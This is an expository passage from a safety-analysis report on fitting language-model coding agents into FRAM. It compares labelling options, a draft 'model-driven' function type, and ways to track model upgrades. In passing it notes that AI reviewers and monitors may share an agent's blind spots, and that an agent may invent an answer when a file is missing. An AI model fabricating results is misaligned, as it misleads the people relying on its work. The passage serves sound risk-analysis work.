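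The human reviewer's rates are the easiest to replace with real ones, since a company can plant known faults and count how many its reviewers find. The share of faults that the agent and the AI reviewer have in common is harder to measure. Kim and colleagues' evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and choosing a wrong option isn't the same as writing a fault and then failing to notice it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reviews research on AI code review and finds that none of the papers it covers directly measured failures shared between a model that writes code and a model that reviews it with no outside check. The invented figure of one half could therefore be far too high or too low.

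## A fourth function type and the alternatives

A company that has never measured how many of an agent's faults get past its reviewers still has to decide which functions to examine first. Type labels are meant to help by letting the analyst form expectations about a function before anyone has observed it. They matter less as records of the function's Output accumulate. Hollnagel keeps the three types for practical reasons, so a replacement only has to be more useful.

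The main test of any option is therefore whether it gives roughly the right expectation when evidence is missing. Analysts also need to agree on the label, because two people who label the same agent differently will build FRAM models that are hard to compare. Suppliers often replace their language models, so the expectation should either still hold after a new release or clearly stop applying.

### How far analysts agree

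Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler (2022) reported in *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model* that no one had formally tested whether FRAM is reliable, meaning that different analysts, or the same analyst at different times, get the same results.

Saurin and Patriarca, in *A taxonomy of interactions in socio-technical systems*, come closest to a measurement. Their taxonomy describes the links between FRAM functions by nine criteria, one of which is who or what performs the function at each end. When they applied it to a university class and a metal-forging plant, they reported agreement of about 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance:

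κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the people who designed the taxonomy, and neither case involved a language model.

Analysts could also get a good overall agreement score while disagreeing about every function that agents perform. Suppose two analysts label 20 functions. They give the same labels to 16, eight technological and eight human, but one labels the four that agents perform as technological and the other labels them as human. They agree on 80% of the functions and would agree on 48% by chance, so κ is 0.32 / 0.52, or about 0.62. The scale that Saurin and Patriarca used counts this as substantial agreement.

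Agreement between analysts isn't enough either. Two analysts who apply Hollnagel's definition literally will both call an agent technological and wrongly expect it to be steady.

No option can guarantee that an old analysis stays correct after a new release. At most, it can show the analyst which parts to redo. Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler also compared the predictions of an existing FRAM model of overtaking with what happened in a driving simulator. The FRAM model predicted only part of what happened, and they concluded that it would not carry over to changed conditions without some adaptation. Putting a new language model inside an agent changes the conditions too.

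| Option | Status | Expectation without evidence | Agreement between analysts | After a new model release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the technological label and override it | Published | Steady, unless somebody objects | High on the label, lower on when to override it | The label gives no reason to check the override |
| Use the human label | New, for comparison | Right size of variation, wrong causes | Low, because the definition covers only people | No warning of a sudden change |
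| Split the agent into several functions | New, built on a published model | Good for three functions, open for the fourth | Fairly high | Shows which functions to re-examine |
| Add a fourth type | Published as a suggestion; the entry is new | Right for most agents | Depends on a clear boundary | Old evidence lapses |
| Drop types and record the sources | Published tools and arguments; the record for agents is new | None | High on measurements, lower on what to record | Each record names its version |

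### Keeping the technological label

Carlucci and colleagues took this option in their model of a coding agent. The option requires no change to the method or the software, because Hollnagel's handbook already allows it. The analyst also has to write down a reason for each exception, which others can then check. Carlucci and colleagues say that qualitative methods like FRAM can't eliminate an analyst's judgements, so they should make them auditable.

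The disadvantage is that the analyst has to suspect the agent before the method gives any warning. Even careful analysts may apply the exception unevenly. Carlucci and colleagues wrote no such exception for the AI reviewer or for the language model in the monitoring software. They do warn that the model in the monitoring software may share the agent's blind spots, and that in that case adjusting the alarm thresholds would not remove them.

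An override also describes a particular agent at one time. After an upgrade, the function keeps its technological label and the old exception stays in the notes, but nothing prompts anyone to reread it.

An organisation could deal with most of this by deciding once that every agent gets the same exception, with the same reasons and a reminder to check again after upgrades, but this would in effect create a fourth function type.

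### Calling the agent human

Classifying the agent as a human function at least puts it among the functions to examine first. The rule for human functions, that variability will appear in practice unless conditions are ideal, also suits a long agent task better than the rule for machines does. The main fault of this classification is that it points the analyst to the wrong causes of variability, such as tiredness and illness.

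The label can also distort how an analyst rates the links between functions. On their criterion for performers, Saurin and Patriarca rate a link as less variable when the performers at both ends usually have the same nature. For example, they give a low variability rating to the link between a bank customer typing a PIN and collecting the cash, because the same person does both. If the agent counts as human, the link with a human reviewer of its code gets the low rating, as if one colleague were passing work to another. If the agent counts as software, the low rating goes to the link with the AI reviewer, where shared mistakes are most likely. Either label would therefore reduce concern about a link that deserves attention.

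Analysts would probably not agree on labelling language-model agents as human functions without a special rule, because Hollnagel defines human functions as the work of individuals or small groups. The human label also prepares analysts badly for model upgrades, which can change the behaviour of many agents at once. People vary from hour to hour, but a company's whole staff doesn't change its habits overnight.

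### Splitting the agent into four functions

A label may fit badly because the agent is doing several things at once. Hydari and Iqbal distinguish the variable behaviour an organisation notices from the model's choice of words and from the differences that tools, surroundings and servers add. Putting all of these into one function gives the same label to sources that behave differently.

Modelling the agent as a single function also hides its repeated cycle of acting and reading the result. Hill and Slater explain that the FRAM software will not connect a function's Output back to the same function, and marks it as unconnected. The cycle becomes visible if choosing an action and carrying it out are separate functions.

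The following split is a new and untested construction. It keeps Carlucci and colleagues' function for policies and permissions, divides their agent function in two, and adds a function that supplies the language model:

| Function | Type | Input | Output | Resource and Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To choose the next action | Unsettled | Task description, tool result | Tool request, explanation of the change | Model version and computing budget; standing instructions |
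| To run tools | Technological | Tool request | Tool result, changed code, session log | Codebase, file and network access; permissions and the developer's approvals |
| To set instructions and permissions | Organisational, in the background | None | Standing instructions, permissions, review rules, alert thresholds | None |
| To release a model version | Organisational, in the background | None | Model version | None |

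This division separates the code from its explanation, whereas Carlucci and colleagues treat the two as one Output. An analyst can then ask what would happen if the reviewer received the code before the explanation.

By default, the software's interpreter, which steps through a model to check that it can run, waits until everything a function needs is present. In this cycle, the agent would never start, because choosing an action would wait for a tool result before any tool had run. Hill and Slater avoided a similar deadlock, in a model of how organisations respond to events and learn from them, by changing the setting that makes a function wait for everything. Here, the analyst would set the Input to "any", so that either the task description or a tool result is enough.

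After the split, running a tool fits the technological default, since the same command on the same files should usually give the same result. Setting permissions and releasing a model fit the organisational default, since these decisions change rarely but have large effects. But choosing the next action still varies from run to run, and none of the three labels describes it well, so splitting only makes the problem smaller and easier to locate.

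An analyst could keep dividing. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) gave agents 19 tasks, from looking up a contact to vague requests such as help with preparing for tomorrow's meetings. It describes runs that use the same tools in the same order but give them different details. For example, two runs might both open the calendar and create a meeting, but schedule it for different times. Choosing the tool could then be one fairly steady function and filling in the details another, more variable one. But the tasks were short, and even the hard ones took only three tool calls on average. The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested at Princeton often changed the order of their actions. Analysts could also disagree about each further division.

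Even the first division is hard to apply when agent software condenses a long conversation before the model continues, because this determines what information the model has when it chooses. A workable rule is to classify anything that follows fixed steps as running tools, and anything a language model writes, including a summary, as choosing.

### What happens in the split model during an upgrade

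The model version doesn't change while the agent works on a single task, so its release can stay in the background. The FRAM software treats any function with only Outputs as a background function and moves it to the foreground when the analyst describes it more fully.

Suppose the company plans an upgrade next month. The analyst gives the release function an Input (the supplier's offer of a new model), a Precondition (test results for that model) and a second Output (notice of the change). FRAM requires each of these to connect to another function, so the analyst must add one function in which the supplier offers the model and another in which somebody tests it. The notice becomes an Input to setting instructions and permissions, which therefore also moves to the foreground. The analysis now has ten functions instead of Carlucci and colleagues' six.

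The extra functions let the analyst use FRAM's usual terms to ask what could go wrong. If the notice arrives a week late, the monitoring software applies the old thresholds to the new model for a week. If the supplier changes the model without telling anyone, the notice never arrives. The agent may also keep using instructions written for its predecessor, which Carlucci and colleagues mention as one way that controls drift.

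The analyst can then trace the model version to every function that uses it. These always include choosing the next action, as well as the AI reviewer and the monitoring software if they run on the same model. Each of these functions needs new tests after the upgrade, but running tools probably doesn't. This is the main advantage of splitting the agent into functions over labelling it as a whole, and it holds even if the type of the choosing function is unsettled.

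### A draft of the fourth type

Carlucci and colleagues suggest that FRAM may benefit from "a formal extension" for functions that are neither traditionally technological nor human, but they don't say what it should contain. Saurin and Patriarca's taxonomy is a precedent for adding a type. It includes "natural agents" such as animals, soil and oceans, and divides technology into software and hardware. But it gives natural agents no default frequency or amplitude, so an analyst can't learn from it how to expect them to vary.

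A fourth type needs those defaults to be useful. The draft below is new and based on the evidence about agents, and "model-driven" is just a convenient name for it.

| Field | Draft entry for model-driven functions |
|---|---|
| Who or what does the work | A trained model that chooses its own steps or writes open-ended results |
| Frequency | High from run to run, with separate and rarer jumps when the model, its settings or its instructions change |
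| Amplitude | Small on many tasks and large on some, with large differences more likely the more choices the model makes in a row |
| Endogenous sources | Random choice of tokens, loss of information in long inputs, learned bias, limits of ability, training goals that conflict with the task |
| Exogenous sources | Server load, surrounding software, instructions and permissions, computing budget, pressure from users or other agents |
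| Correlation between copies | High for mistakes the model tends to make, low for random differences between runs, and uncertain but often considerable between different models |
| When variability is realised | Always, until repeated runs of the same task with the current version show otherwise |

Hollnagel's rules depend on working conditions, but the last row of the draft uses a test result because an agent that accepts any request has no clear nominal conditions. The result is valid only until the model changes, after which the analyst needs to repeat the test.

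The row on copies has no equivalent in FRAM's existing defaults. Suppose an insurer has 200 agents, and each has a 1% chance of misreading a new rule about flood damage. If they err independently, about two will misread it, and there is practically no chance that 50 will. If they always err together, there is a 99% chance that none misreads it and a 1% chance that all 200 do. The average is two agents in both cases, but only the shared error could affect every flood claim. Copies of a real model would fall between these extremes.

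Saurin and Patriarca's taxonomy already covers part of this. They point out that a FRAM model doesn't show how many people or machines perform the same function in parallel, and propose recording the number. Having more of them creates more unintended interactions but also more chances to help, as when one nurse advises another in the same room. Extra copies of an agent can also take over each other's work, but they are much less likely than people are to notice each other's mistakes, so the number alone would be a misleading measure of the protection they provide.

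Someone would have to review the entry every year or so, and it isn't clear who would do it. Its claims about copies and upgrades should last as long as companies run many copies of one model and replace it from time to time. Its claims about frequency and amplitude describe the agents of 2025 and 2026, and a future agent could be much steadier.

### One default for a classifier and an agent

A new type for everything that contains a language model would group a program that only sorts a hospital's letters into four piles with an agent that spends a day repairing code. The same default would be wrong for at least one of them, which was also the objection to calling agents technological. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly distinguishes agents from other systems that contain a language model, and ranks agents by complexity and autonomy. It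 also says that agents can handle more varied situations because they don't follow a set plan, but that this often makes them less reliable.

The best reply is to define the type by how much the model decides, not by what the software is made of. Two questions would settle most cases:

- Does the model decide how many steps to take, or in what order?
- Can its Output be something that nobody listed in advance?

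If the answer to both is no, the function stays technological. The letter sorter stays technological because it makes one choice from four labels. A program that drafts replies to patients belongs to the new type because nobody has listed the possible replies, and the coding agent belongs to it on both counts. If the hospital lets the letter sorter look up a patient's records when it is unsure, the answer to the first question becomes yes, and the sorter moves to the new type. That seems right, because the same letter could now end up in different piles depending on what the program chooses to look up.

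Agents of this type would still differ, since one that takes three steps is usually more predictable than one that takes 300. Under the entry, analysts should expect larger differences when the model makes more choices in a row. FRAM has other wide categories too. For example, pressing a start button and performing heart surgery are both human functions, and analysts are supposed to adjust their expectations to the job.

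Wrongly expecting variation is also a less serious mistake than wrongly expecting steadiness. If an analyst wrongly expects the program that drafts replies to vary, someone at the hospital spends an afternoon running it repeatedly and finds that it doesn't. If the analyst wrongly expects it to be steady, nobody may test it, and the first sign of trouble could be a patient with the wrong instructions. This reply works only while the default is usually right, because analysts will stop taking the default seriously if they find it wrong too often.

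A stronger objection is that analysts may need a default less for agents than for people. A hospital can't ask a surgeon to repeat a past day's work 20 times, but it can usually run an agent on the same task 20 times overnight. The evidence that a default type replaces is therefore easier to get for agents. This helps a company that has access to the agent and a safe copy of the task, but not a regulator, an outside researcher, or an engineer designing a system that hasn't been built yet. Carlucci and colleagues, as outsiders, were in that position.

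### Recording the sources without a type

The most radical option is to stop classifying agents' functions by type. Hill and Slater lean towards this when they describe functions as "agent agnostic". If a function is defined by what it produces, it should not matter who or what produces it. Slater also wants a shared vocabulary for human and machine functions.

This seems to ignore that how an Output varies depends on what produces it, but Hill and Slater's example of boiling water suggests a way around the difficulty. The function *to boil water* doesn't specify a kettle. Instead, upstream functions supply the kettle's power, the amount of water and the heating time, and an equation gives the temperature. A litre reaches 91.7°C in five minutes, while two litres reach only 55.85°C. The equipment's properties enter the model as data, so the analyst doesn't have to classify the function that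 uses them.

An agent's properties could enter in the same way. Hollnagel notes that a FRAM model doesn't directly represent endogenous and exogenous sources, and that the software of 2018 could hold them only in a free-text description. Metadata can hold them as named values instead. The following record for *to choose the next action* is a new example with invented figures:

| Name | Value |
|---|---|
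| Model version last tested | 5 |
| Runs of the same task | 20 |
| Usable results | 17 |
| Main known source of variation | Choice of search terms |
| Sources not yet examined | Long inputs, server load |

The release function can pass the current version number along the couplings to every function that uses the model. Hill and Slater's software has a special value that keeps a function on hold until a condition is met. The analyst could use it to hold the function for choosing an action if the version number that arrives is higher than the one last tested. After an upgrade, the FRAM model would then stop at that function until somebody tested the new version and updated the record. This reminder is more direct than any the other options provide, but it works only if someone enters the new version number. The software can also draw random numbers, so the analyst could make the function succeed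 about 17 times in 20 and see the effects downstream.

Hollnagel's warning about large sets of categories gives this option some support, though three or four types are not many. He says that analysts don't need large sets because FRAM describes small and large events in the same way, and he allows that a different set of aspects might be possible.

David Woods, Hollnagel's co-author, offers a more developed alternative to types. His 2018 theory of graceful extensibility is about what he calls units of adaptive behaviour, which can be of any kind. The theory covers biological, cognitive and human systems at all scales, according to the IEEE Control Systems Society's *Conference Plenary Lecture*, an abstract of a talk on it. All of these systems have limits and regularly meet surprises at those limits. They need to be able to stretch when that happens to remain viable, whereas a brittle system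 suddenly fails.

An analyst who followed Woods would ask what an agent's limits are, what happens near them, and who or what can help when it reaches them. The same questions apply to a nurse or a purchasing department, so the analyst doesn't have to decide which one the agent resembles. They also reveal hidden weaknesses better than a type label does. For example, an agent with a good record on ordinary tasks may still invent an answer when a file is missing instead of asking for the file.

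Woods's theory also covers whether a unit can go on adapting over time. *Plus c’est la même chose, plus ça change* (2021), a blog post on the theory, quotes his requirement that it explain how "a unit at any scale" can "adjust how it adapts". A coding agent that tries a second repair when the first one fails is adapting. To adjust how it adapts, it would have to learn from a bad month, for example by asking for help sooner. At present, people usually make such changes by rewriting its instructions or replacing the model, so the unit that keeps adapting may be the company and the agent together. The theory helps the analyst decide what to find out about an unfamiliar agent, but in the meantime it provides no default estimate of how much the agent will vary.

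The record above is useful because somebody ran the task 20 times. The main weakness of dropping types is that an untested agent would have an empty record, which an analyst could easily mistake for a steady function. Analysts might also record different things. Categories that users invent suit individual projects but make their models harder to compare.

Both problems would shrink if all analysts used the same list of sources and had to enter "unknown" where they had no evidence. They would still have to decide whether to examine an agent with six unknowns before a pump with none. Most would probably choose the agent, because other agents have varied in the past. If they agreed on that rule in advance and wrote it down, they would have the same default that a fourth type would provide.
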